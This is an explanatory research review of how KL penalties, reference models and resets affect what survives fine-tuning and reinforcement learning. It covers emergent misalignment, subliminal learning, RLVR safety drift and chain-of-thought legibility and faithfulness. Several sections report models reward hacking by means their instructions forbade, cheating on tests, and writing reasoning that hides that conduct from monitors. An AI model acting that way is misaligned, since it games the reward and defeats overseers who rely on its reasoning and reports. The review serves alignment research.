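A model trained on bad medical advice could learn at least two lessons, "give bad advice" or "give bad advice about medicine only". Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the first is easier to learn. Kaczér and colleagues summarise Soligo and colleagues' results as showing that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights and is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment. One can think of the narrow lesson as the general one plus a condition, which the data doesn't teach because every example is about medicine. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. No schedule gave notably better general conduct at a similar or lower training loss.

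A KL penalty can supply the missing condition. Soligo and colleagues found that it suppresses broad misalignment, but that a little further training without it brings the misalignment back. Their account of the two solutions suggests that this happens because the KL term penalizes the general solution without changing the training examples. Once the term is removed, training again moves towards the general solution because it is easier.

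A related experiment shows that a penalty's protection can last after the penalty is gone. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to favour a certain animal, then trained copies of the original model on the teacher's solutions to maths problems, after removing any that mentioned the animal. Without a penalty, the average probability of naming the animal as a favourite rose by 3.3 percentage points. It rose by only 0.9 points when they added a KL penalty towards the original instruction-tuned model, at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and falling to zero by the end. Maths performance improved by 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it.

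Applying the penalty only in the first pass also worked well, while applying it mainly at the end gave a worse trade-off than a constant penalty. The two findings may be compatible, because liking an animal contributes little to solving maths problems. By the time the penalty fades, the model has learned most of the task and is under little pressure to acquire the trait. But when the task itself is to give bad medical advice, any further training on it rewards the general solution again.

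Fine-tuning can also hold a model close to an aligned one in just a few internal features. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 features of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that could both cause and reverse misalignment when adjusted by hand. During fine-tuning, they penalised only changes from the original model in the harmful direction. Averaged over six domains, this cut emergent misalignment by 93% and reduced the narrow behaviour being trained by about 4%, a better trade-off than a KL penalty gave. With longer training, however, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. Their tests suggest that it returned by other routes through the same or earlier layers.

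These findings don't establish that the misaligned model has simply reverted to the pretrained model's behavior. Zhang and colleagues scored both models' answers to the same questions, and the correlation between the scores averaged only about 0.3. Pretraining may influence which questions get misaligned answers, but the fine-tuning data matter too.

### A penalty on a few hundred safe answers

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues applied the penalty to separate data instead of the customer's. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and penalised KL divergence from the original model on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model could then learn the medical behaviour freely, as long as it kept its old probabilities on the safe answers.

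Adding those 300 examples to the training data failed and made general conduct slightly worse. Giving them more weight helped but worsened performance on the medical task. Of the seven methods the team compared, DPO that preferred aligned answers to misaligned ones and the KL penalty gave the best trade-offs, though neither avoided the conflict entirely.

The same examples work much better in a penalty than as training data. The answers came from a source other than Qwen, and training on them teaches the model to reproduce those particular texts, which it can do while its behavior elsewhere gets worse. The penalty uses the examples only as places to compare the two models, and at each token it compares the probabilities they give to every possible next token, not just the one in the text. The two methods would have been much more alike if Qwen had written the answers itself.

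The second experiment shows how far such protection extends. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some of them, a user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always right. The model improved at maths but also learned to confirm wrong answers, both in maths and in other subjects. To prevent this, the team used examples in which the assistant corrects a user about a capital city. The KL penalty was again among the more promising methods, but the best method was one that removes the part of each update that conflicts with the alignment examples. Results varied widely across six training runs.

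Protection depended on how close the alignment examples were to the behaviour at risk. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. A company that fine-tunes models for many customers would therefore need examples of, or at least close to, every kind of behaviour it wants to keep.

### Safety drift under verifiable rewards

RLVR rewards correct answers, which seems to have little to do with safety. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, turned this intuition into a bound. They sort a model's possible answers to a prompt into patterns and assume that each pattern has a fixed chance g of earning the reward and a fixed chance s of being safe. Let w = exp(g/β). The optimum is again the reward-tilted reference, so its average safety is the reference model's average of s · w divided by its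 average of w. Subtracting the reference model's average safety gives

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / average of w,

where the covariance and the average are taken over the reference model's answers. Cho and colleagues state this as an upper limit on the size of the change, but for the exact optimum the two sides are equal.

If success and safety are statistically independent under the reference model, their covariance is zero and so is the change in safety, whatever β is. Without independence, the paper proves only that the change is at most the square root of the χ² divergence from the optimum to the reference. That limit is often too loose to help. For example, at a very small β the optimum keeps only the successful answers. If the reference model succeeds half the time, the limit is then 1, which rules nothing out because safety runs from 0 to 1.

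The independence assumption fails whenever unsafe conduct earns the reward more or less often than safe conduct. Suppose a coding model solves a problem honestly 30% of the time, cheats in a way that passes the tests 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. With a small β, the optimum passes every time, and 25% of its answers are cheats. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with exploitable rewards consistently exploited them, with or without a KL penalty. This led to severe misalignment on some tests but not on others, and the misalignment was greater without the penalty. The assumption may also fail without cheating, since *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment that appears as a model's reasoning becomes stronger.

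To test the theory, Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. Pooled across these models, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR. It rose by 24.8 points in two models that other groups had trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Their training data also differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the training method alone.

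The pooled figure obscures some losses because it includes runs that started from models without safety training. One of those models gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts in the largest collection before training and to 38.0% or 52.6% afterward, depending on the run. All three runs that started from aligned models became worse on that collection. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 9.9% to 15.7%, and two 7-billion-parameter models went from 14.3% to 17.1% and 14.9%. The 32-billion-parameter model barely changed on the smaller collections. RLVR did much less damage than the supervised training, which took the same 32-billion-parameter model to 27.5% and 50.3%.

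It is also doubtful that the penalty caused this result. In the team's own runs β was 0.0001 or 0.001, so the penalty for even 100 nats of divergence would have been at most a tenth of the reward for one correct answer. Training a model on its own samples tends to change it less even without a penalty, and the team did not run a comparison with β set to zero.

### Which prompts the penalty has to cover

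Another gap in the theorem is that its formula holds only for prompts on which training also measures the penalty. Cho and colleagues define the objective as an average over training prompts, which were maths problems, so whether the model refuses or fulfils a request for a weapon does not affect its score. The formula predicts no change in safety because a harmful request offers no reward, which makes w constant, but that prediction does not cover requests outside the training prompts. The refusals stay in place because the same weights handle both kinds of prompt, and emergent misalignment shows how unreliable that protection is.

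The same distinction explains much of the difference between the two fine-tuning studies. Kaczér and colleagues measured the penalty on the customer's examples, where the model was supposed to change, so it suppressed the narrow behaviour directly and the broad misalignment only as a side effect. Azarbal and colleagues measured it on the conduct they wanted to keep. Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training probably worked for the same reason.

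Developers who want to preserve an aligned model's conduct should therefore apply the divergence penalty to requests where that conduct matters, including harmful ones, and largely exempt the new task. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) narrows the penalty further, to the tokens within an answer that bear on safety. However well the requests are chosen, though, the penalty will also preserve any weaknesses in the reference model, such as safety training that changed only the first few words of its refusals.

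## Penalties that keep written reasoning natural

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. A KL penalty on the whole output also covers this text, even when the reward depends only on the answer. Developers want this text to stay close to human writing so that they can read it to learn how the model reached its answer.

### Why people read the reasoning

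*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers use automated monitors to read the reasoning and flag suspicious passages, so that someone can block or review what follows. Researchers have already found plain statements of intent in written reasoning, including "Let's sabotage". Reading it has also helped them notice when a test result came from a software bug or a memorised answer.

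A model's written reasoning is likely to be informative for two reasons. First, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and results from later layers can return to earlier ones only through the tokens already written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it, though this is only a habit and training could remove it.

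Neither reason guarantees that people can understand the text, since a model could use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't do this, because pretraining gives them a strong "natural language prior". Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, give the same explanation for the readable reasoning they see at Google DeepMind. On this view, legible reasoning comes from the pretrained model's likelihood, and later training can only preserve that legibility or lose it.

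Rewarding outcomes alone does nothing to keep written reasoning natural. In RLHF, nearly all of the training signal came from text that people had written or judged, whereas RLVR gives a correct answer the same reward whatever text came before it. If a chain of fragments leads to the right answer as often as clear English does, it gets the same reward on average. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models rewarded only for outcomes drifted away from legible English, and they warn that more reinforcement learning could bring more drift.

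This indifference also has an advantage. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that reasoning is more candid when training never punishes it, and that training on outcomes selects for reasoning that helps produce the answer. A developer who rewards natural-looking reasoning might therefore get more readable but less informative text.

### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

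*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents one case of drift. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought.

This happened despite a KL penalty, but the penalty was weak, with β at 0.001. Suppose the reference model would switch to Chinese at some point in the reasoning once in 1,000 times. Always switching there would add 6.9 nats of KL divergence and reduce the reward by about 0.007, while a correct answer adds 1. (This comparison is rough because DeepSeek's algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers.) The team also replaced the reference model with the latest trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty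 measured only drift since the last replacement. The team reports no run with a stronger penalty or a fixed reference, so the result doesn't rule out that a KL penalty could prevent language mixing.

For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. During reinforcement learning it then added a reward equal to

words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

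Reasoning that is 90% English gets a reward of 0.9 when the target language is English. DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without it. Language consistency fell steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and made coding scores slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people found the output easier to read.

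The language reward measures only which language the words belong to, so a string such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has written, would receive the full reward for English. A KL penalty discourages such strings because they are very improbable under most reference models, but it also discourages every other departure from the reference, including useful ones.

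Reasoning can also drift towards the habits of pretraining. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) used the same training algorithm in multilingual experiments and found that reasoning in other languages reverted to the language that dominated pretraining. Performance in languages with little training data fell drastically. A penalty for diverging from the base model might help little here if the base model already gives substantial probability to reasoning in the dominant language.

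### A study of 14 models and a faulty server

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose compared 14 reasoning models. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote passages of nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, then returned to coherent prose in the final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and harder questions produced less legible reasoning.

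Jose tested R1 on 100 graduate-level science questions with the answer options removed, drawing three responses to each. GPT-4o scored the reasoning, with higher scores for less legible text, and R1 averaged 4.30. In another experiment, Jose cut reasoning off at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible text helped the model answer. However, if the cut also removed later readable steps, the figure overstates the illegible text's contribution.

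The R1 result depended on which company was running the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a forum note, describes a rerun of Jose's code through a different hosting company. The average score fell to about 2.3, and no response scored above 5. The second company's R1 was also more accurate, with 28.8% of its answers wrong compared with 40.3% before. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Much of the gibberish therefore probably came from a badly configured server.

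Jose replied to the note that he found this convincing and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. He added that the grader had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. He still thought a model might get some use out of text people can't read, even if it would do better with readable text. In a larger sample of 100 responses to each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness were barely correlated overall, though on many individual questions they were correlated, either positively or negatively.

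A judge's impression is only one way to score legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) study whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning, which matters when a small model monitors a large one or learns from it.

### Natural drift or a fault of training

Researchers on the forum LessWrong disagree about how to interpret odd reasoning text. Some think that reasoning style drifts by default when models are trained with outcome rewards, because nothing constrains it. They point to R1-Zero and to o3, which used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as web text does. They discount the Claude models' readable reasoning because Anthropic trained the reasoning of earlier models directly and then trained later models on text from those models.

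Others consider the odd text a fault of particular training runs, or a human habit. One of them read hundreds of chains of thought from open models, looking most closely at DeepSeek V3.2, which was trained with a penalty on length. Late in a long problem, this model drops verbs and abbreviates names. The abbreviations often save no tokens, though the result looks like the start of a more compact language. "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes one, and a 92-token passage in shorthand took only 89 with the words written out. One stray Chinese phrase contained a typing error that people make on phonetic keyboards. The writer concluded that the model was imitating people's hurried notes from its training data. Another participant added that many models more capable than o3 write much closer to ordinary English.

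New information about o3 complicates both positions. According to a researcher who studied transcripts from before the model's safety training, the repetition of odd words came mostly from that last stage, in which OpenAI trained the reasoning on examples. The earlier transcripts had much less repetition, but some words in them had already taken on new meanings.

The two explanations have different implications for a KL penalty. If reasoning drifts because nothing constrains it, a penalty supplies the missing constraint. If a model has learned shorthand from human notes, the base model already gives that shorthand a fair probability, and a penalty towards the base model would preserve it. Developers would then need a reference model fine-tuned on readable reasoning.

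### Readable is not the same as faithful

Reasoning is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. A fluent argument for a choice the model made on other grounds is readable but not faithful. Shah and Farquhar write that reasoning is often unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it, but should be informative on tasks that require it.

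*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* compares ways of fine-tuning a language model on chess before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it to predict the best move directly led to the strongest play, but after reinforcement learning the model's reasoning was inconsistent with the move it chose. Fine-tuning it on sequences of several moves led to comparable play, with reasoning that agreed with the moves.

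The pattern also appears outside chess. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tracked two properties during RLVR: whether the reasoning causally affects the answer, and whether an outside verifier who reads it reaches the same answer. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Supervised training on a small set of good reasoning examples before RLVR raised both substantially, and they rose further during RLVR. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the answer depends on the written reasoning.

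Rewards on the reasoning text can help or harm. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) divides the total reward into one part that depends on the final output and another that depends on the reasoning text. The two parts are aligned if reasoning that earns more reward also leads to better outputs, as when a developer rewards sound steps in a proof. They are orthogonal if the model can satisfy the reward on the text and still describe its real method, as with a reward for writing in capital letters. They conflict if text that describes the real method can't earn the reward on the text. In tests on two tasks, reasoning became less informative under conflicting rewards but not under the other two kinds.

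### The KL penalty as a reward on reasoning

A KL penalty belongs in this classification too, even when the developer never scores the reasoning. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, folding the penalty into the reward gives every token its own reward of

β · log q(token | text so far) − β · log p(token | text so far).

The first term, which favours text that is likely under the reference model, applies to the reasoning as much as to the answer. A reasoning token to which the reference model gives a probability of 1/2 earns 6.2β more from this term than one with a probability of 1/1,000. (DeepSeek subtracts its penalty from the training objective instead of the reward, which changes the gradient but still pulls the reasoning towards the reference model.)

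The exact solution shows what this does to faithfulness. Let c be the reasoning and a the answer, and suppose that the reward depends only on a. The optimum is

t(c, a) = q(c, a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

To get the probability of the reasoning given the answer, divide this by its sum over all possible reasoning. The exponential and Z are the same for every c, so they cancel, leaving

t(c | a) = q(c | a).

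At the optimum, the reasoning that accompanies a particular answer has the same distribution as in the reference model. The penalty therefore keeps that reasoning as faithful or unfaithful as the reference model's.

Suppose that only one answer earns a reward and that the reference model can find it by a trick. In 1% of its attempts, the model writes about the trick, and half of those attempts give the answer. In the other 99%, it writes an ordinary derivation that never mentions the trick, but 5% of those attempts use the trick anyway and give the answer. Rewarded outputs that mention the trick therefore make up 0.5% of all attempts, and rewarded outputs that don't make up 4.95%. Training may make the answer far more common, but about 91% of the rewarded outputs will still contain an ordinary derivation that leaves out the trick.

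If the reference model could use the trick without mentioning it only 0.01% of the time, about 98% of the rewarded outputs would mention it. This agrees with the argument that reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's comparison

In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported preliminary evidence that a KL penalty can make reasoning less faithful. They used reinforcement learning to train two open 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5, on very hard programming problems. With or without the penalty, the models learned to earn the reward in ways their instructions prohibited. A language model judged whether each model's reasoning matched what it had done.

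The main comparison changed only the penalty and used three random seeds for Olmo and one for Qwen. Olmo's reasoning matched its behaviour without the penalty and was consistently less faithful with it. Qwen's mismatch rate rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it. With β at 0.02, the penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total training loss.

The researchers currently think the penalty suppresses text describing the forbidden conduct, because the starting model usually writes about solving the problem honestly. The conduct survives because it earns the reward and the model can carry it out without discussing it. In support of this, the KL divergence on the reasoning tokens was much lower in the run with unfaithful reasoning than in one where the team rewarded faithfulness. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, the penalty acted as a reward that conflicted with the reward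 on the output.

Applying the penalty only to the answer cut the mismatch rate to about half. The formula predicts a larger improvement, because if the reasoning carries no penalty, the best policy is to write whatever makes the rewarded answer most natural for the reference model. In the example above, that is the reasoning about the trick. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so pressure on one can affect the other, as Korbak and colleagues had warned. When the team kept the penalty and also deducted 0.5 points for a mismatch, with success worth 4 points, nearly all of the reasoning became faithful. However, the same judge determined the deductions and measured the improvement, so a separate judge would give better evidence.

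Models whose reasoning was fully faithful to their behaviour had about three times the misalignment rate on other tests. This held for models trained without a penalty and for the model trained with both the penalty and the reward for faithfulness, so the missing penalty can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that a model that writes openly about bad conduct may absorb it more deeply and carry it over to new situations. If so, a penalty that makes the reasoning less informative could also limit how far the bad conduct spreads. Both findings come from two models and one kind of task, so they need replication.

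### What laboratories disclose

The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish whether they apply a KL penalty to reasoning, so it is unknown whether any of this applies to the most widely used models. Among developers of open models, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, have described such penalties or close equivalents, while some other recipes have none.

Developers of open models disclose somewhat more about other pressures on the reasoning, according to *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*. Alibaba removed incomprehensible text and guesswork from the reasoning examples for Qwen3. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward model evaluated R1's reasoning as well as its answers, and MiniMax trained M1's reasoning heavily against a reward model. The published descriptions of GLM-4.5 and Llama Nemotron don't make clear whether any reward depended on the reasoning.

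OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have made the models' reasoning much less informative. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* agreed, and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. The UK researchers argue that a KL penalty also counts as training on the reasoning, and that companies claiming not to train on reasoning should say whether they use one.

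## Choosing, moving or dropping the reference model

Developers who use a KL penalty choose a reference model as well as a value for β. They usually choose the model that training starts from and keep it fixed for the whole run. Some instead replace the reference with newer copies of the trained model as training proceeds, and many recent recipes have no reference model. Developers make these choices mainly for performance and stability, but the choices also affect how much of the original model's behaviour survives.

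### How small β can get in DPO

In DPO, the reference is normally the SFT model that training is supposed to improve. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β for two SFT models with 7 billion parameters, one built on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained both on 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with its own on 804 instructions. The scores are roughly the percentage of comparisons each model won, adjusted for length:

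| β | Mistral-based model | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text |

Earlier recipes for both models had set β to 0.1. The best values were five to ten times smaller, but halving them lowered the Mistral-based model's score by almost 4 points and left Tulu 2 worse than before DPO.

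A small β helps because the SFT model often ranks answers wrongly. On held-out pairs, the Mistral-based SFT model gave the better answer the higher probability only 43.5% of the time. After DPO, this rose to 49.5% at β = 0.1 and 60.5% at β = 0.01. A reference model can easily give the worse of two answers a log-probability 20 nats higher if that answer is much shorter. If the better answer's reward is 1 higher, it becomes the more likely answer under the optimal policy only when β is below 0.05.

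A penalty on whole answers, however, evidently doesn't prevent the probabilities of a few tokens from changing enormously as β falls. Liu and colleagues found average changes of around 10 nats for some tokens, a factor of about 22,000. The marker that ends an answer lost the most probability, so the models wrote longer answers. At its best β, the Mistral-based model averaged 359 tokens per answer, up from 205.

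They also tried removing the reference model from the DPO loss, which leaves only a bonus for varied output to oppose the reward. The best score fell to 12.84, and answers grew to an average of 745 tokens. ORPO, which replaces the reference model with extra training on the preferred answers, scored 14.7. That beats the earlier DPO recipe for the same model (13.42), but not DPO at its best β. Comparisons between methods with and without a reference model can therefore depend on how carefully β was tuned.

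### A stronger reference model

The reference can be a different model from the starting one. Liu and colleagues also tried two stronger references, Mistral's own 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and Llama 3 70B. The Mistral-based model's best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25 with the Mistral reference, but fell to 15.37 with the much stronger Llama reference. Tulu 2 scored 10.46 with itself as the reference, 11.17 with Llama 3 and only 7.85 with Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained, for instance by coming from the same family. Four pairings are weak evidence, and they did not measure how similar the models were.

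The best β with a suitable stronger reference was 1.0, about 50 to 100 times the best value when the starting model was the reference. At a large β, the DPO loss is high mainly where the trained model favours the preferred answer less strongly than the reference does. A strong penalty with a stronger reference therefore moves the model away from its starting point, and training partly copies the reference's preferences, which would explain why the Mistral-based model ended so close to its reference's score of 20.55.

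### A reference model that lacks a good behaviour

A reference model can also limit training because of behaviours it rarely or never produces. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) examines distillation, in which developers train a small model on text written by a larger one. Developers often distil first and then run preference training on the small model, because that takes less compute. But distillation tends to keep the larger model's common behaviours and lose rare ones, including good ones.

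Suppose a large model gives a careful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a distilled model gives it once in a billion, and both otherwise give an ordinary answer. To become as likely as the ordinary answer, the careful one needs about 6.9β more reward if the large model is the reference and 20.7β if the distilled model is. Reinforcement learning can also reward the careful answer only if the model produces it during training. In a million samples, the large model would produce it about 1,000 times and the distilled model would almost certainly never produce it. Lowering β reduces the reward needed, but it doesn't add careful answers to those samples.

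Cha and Cho argue that DPO has a similar weakness, because its gradient vanishes when the reference model gives the preferred answer a tiny probability. But DPO usually starts with the trained model equal to the reference, so the gradient is initially at full strength for every pair and fades only as training proceeds. Suppose the reference makes the preferred answer a million times less likely than the rejected one. Once training has narrowed that to a factor of a thousand, the gradient at β = 0.7 is under 2% of its initial size, so training on that pair has almost stopped even though the model still ranks the rejected answer higher.

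One experiment compared aligning a model before distilling it with aligning it afterwards, using a toy problem in which a model produces points on a plane and the real data form eight clusters. The original model covered six clusters, a distilled copy covered three or four, and the reward favoured a single cluster. Across 20 random seeds, aligning the six-cluster model and then distilling it generally earned more reward than distilling first. This held for two reinforcement-learning algorithms and for DPO.

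Aligning first also gave higher rewards in a test with small language models, but that test is less convincing. It compared aligning a 360-million-parameter model with aligning a 135-million-parameter one, so size could explain part of the difference. The reward favoured text to which the larger model already assigned a high probability, so the test didn't involve a rare behaviour. The only prompt was the word "The", which Cha and Cho list as a limitation.

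### Several reference models at once

Developers could try to fill such gaps by penalising divergence from several models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the optimum for a weighted sum of KL penalties. If the weights α₁, α₂ and so on add up to 1, the sum is the average, over answers from the trained model, of

log p(y) − log( q₁(y)^α₁ · q₂(y)^α₂ · … ).

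Apart from a constant, a weighted average of the penalties for several reference models equals the penalty for a single reference model, which is their weighted geometric mean. Suppose one model gives an answer a probability of 1 in 100 and another gives it 1 in a million. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, before rescaling to make the probabilities sum to 1, whereas an ordinary average would be about 1 in 200. If either model gives an answer zero probability, so does the geometric mean.

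Under this penalty, the combined reference mainly keeps behaviour that is likely under all the models, somewhat like the pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues, although the paper presents multiple references as a way to broaden a model's perspective. The combined reference is therefore more useful for excluding bad behaviour than for recovering good behaviour that one of the models lacks. The paper cites an earlier approximation by Le and others that is even more restrictive. It uses the weighted harmonic mean, which is about 1 in 500,000 in this example.

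### Reference resets

During a long run, a fixed reference model can become a growing obstacle, because the penalty increases as the trained model moves away from it. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, dealt with this while training a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used about 136,000 problems with checkable answers, including maths, code and logic puzzles, and around 16,000 GPU-hours. Their procedure was as follows:

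1. Use the starting model as the reference, with a very small penalty (β = 0.0001).
2. During training, track the KL divergence, the variety of the output and the scores on a set of validation problems.
3. When the scores fall or stop improving, make a copy of the current model the new reference.
4. Clear the optimiser's running record of past gradients, make any changes to the data or settings, and carry on.

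When the team extended its first run without a reset, scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. Over eight runs, average scores rose by 14.7% in maths and 13.9% in coding.

It is hard to tell how much the new reference contributed, because each reset also cleared the optimiser state and several coincided with other changes, such as new data or more samples per problem. At β = 0.0001, the penalty for a divergence of 100 nats is roughly 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Clearing the optimiser state may therefore have mattered more than moving the reference.

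In theory, resets should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies the current reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so if every round reached its optimum, the result after k rounds would be proportional to

q(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β ).

This is also the optimum for the original reference with a penalty of β/k. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared the two approaches in practice in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and, like Gao and colleagues, measured quality with a separate "gold" reward model. With a 1-billion-parameter model, resets beat every fixed β they tried. Five rounds at β = 0.3 have the same theoretical optimum as one round at 0.06. Both methods scored similarly on the reward model used in training, but the gold score was clearly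 higher with resets. Lowering β step by step while keeping the original reference also helped, but less.

Resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model rated above human-written ones by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of four models and made almost no difference for the fourth. On a set of general instructions, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for the smallest of three models, slightly worse for the middle one and 3.6 points worse for the largest. Resetting the reference in DPO changed little.

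Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains on summaries to the shape of the reward. They reason that a score is probably wrong if a small change to the answer changes it greatly. Late in each round, the gradient shrinks and the model settles in flatter regions, where they found the reward model to be more accurate. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions instead of tokens, and a model could also settle in a region that is flat but wrong. Still, penalising the size of the gradient directly, without a reference model, gave the best results for all three models on general instructions.

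### What a chain of resets does to closeness

Resets remove any fixed limit on how far a model can move from the original. Suppose the original model shows some behaviour once in a million answers, the behaviour earns 1 more than anything else, and β = 0.2. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the behaviour by e⁵, or about 148:

| Round | Probability of the behaviour | KL from that round's reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
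|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 77% | 2.4 | 10.0 |

With a fixed reference, the behaviour would have stayed at 0.015%. The three rounds' divergences add up to only 2.5 nats, but the final model is 10 nats from the original, because the KL divergence between the first and last models can exceed the sum of the divergences between successive ones. So when a developer reports a small KL divergence after a reset, readers learn little about how close the model is to the original.

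Resetting the reference matters most when the reference is an aligned model. If the model has become less safe since the last reset, the new reference is less safe too, and the penalty then helps to keep the model that way. Developers could use a second, fixed reference for harmful requests and reset only the one for the new task.

### Training without a reference model

Removing the reference avoids these choices and saves the computation of running a second model. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, has no KL term in its objective, and *UloRL* (2025) adopted the same change for training on very long answers. *Scaling Up RL* summarises the argument that models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to write long chains of thought, so a KL penalty would hold them back. The penalty would also put pressure on the chain of thought itself.

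Lambert reports that GLM-5, a 2026 open-weight model, was trained without the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. He thinks the main reason for the trend is that verifiable rewards are much harder to overoptimise than reward models.

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal, with up to 64 tool calls per task. According to Lambert, a co-author, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it. Runs often collapsed after 300 steps, and the team made them more stable by computing the model's last layer at higher precision, sampling more answers per task and improving the agents' isolated environments. With less noise from this infrastructure, a run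 could train smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300. Their 9-billion-parameter agent improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of such tasks.

When the NVIDIA team trained without a penalty, however, the variety of the model's output fell sharply early on, which leaves reinforcement learning with few alternatives to compare. Even a small penalty (β = 0.0001) reduced the problem, but so did a change from *DAPO* that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The team thinks removing the penalty suits base models better than models like its own, which had learned to write coherent reasoning before reinforcement learning.

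The reliability of the reward matters more. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths, either with a program that checked the answer or with another small language model as the judge, which saw the correct answer. These are the trained models' true accuracies on test problems:

| Training | Reward from a program | Reward from a model judge |
|---|---|---|
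| None (starting model) | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty, no reference | 75.7% | 67.8% |

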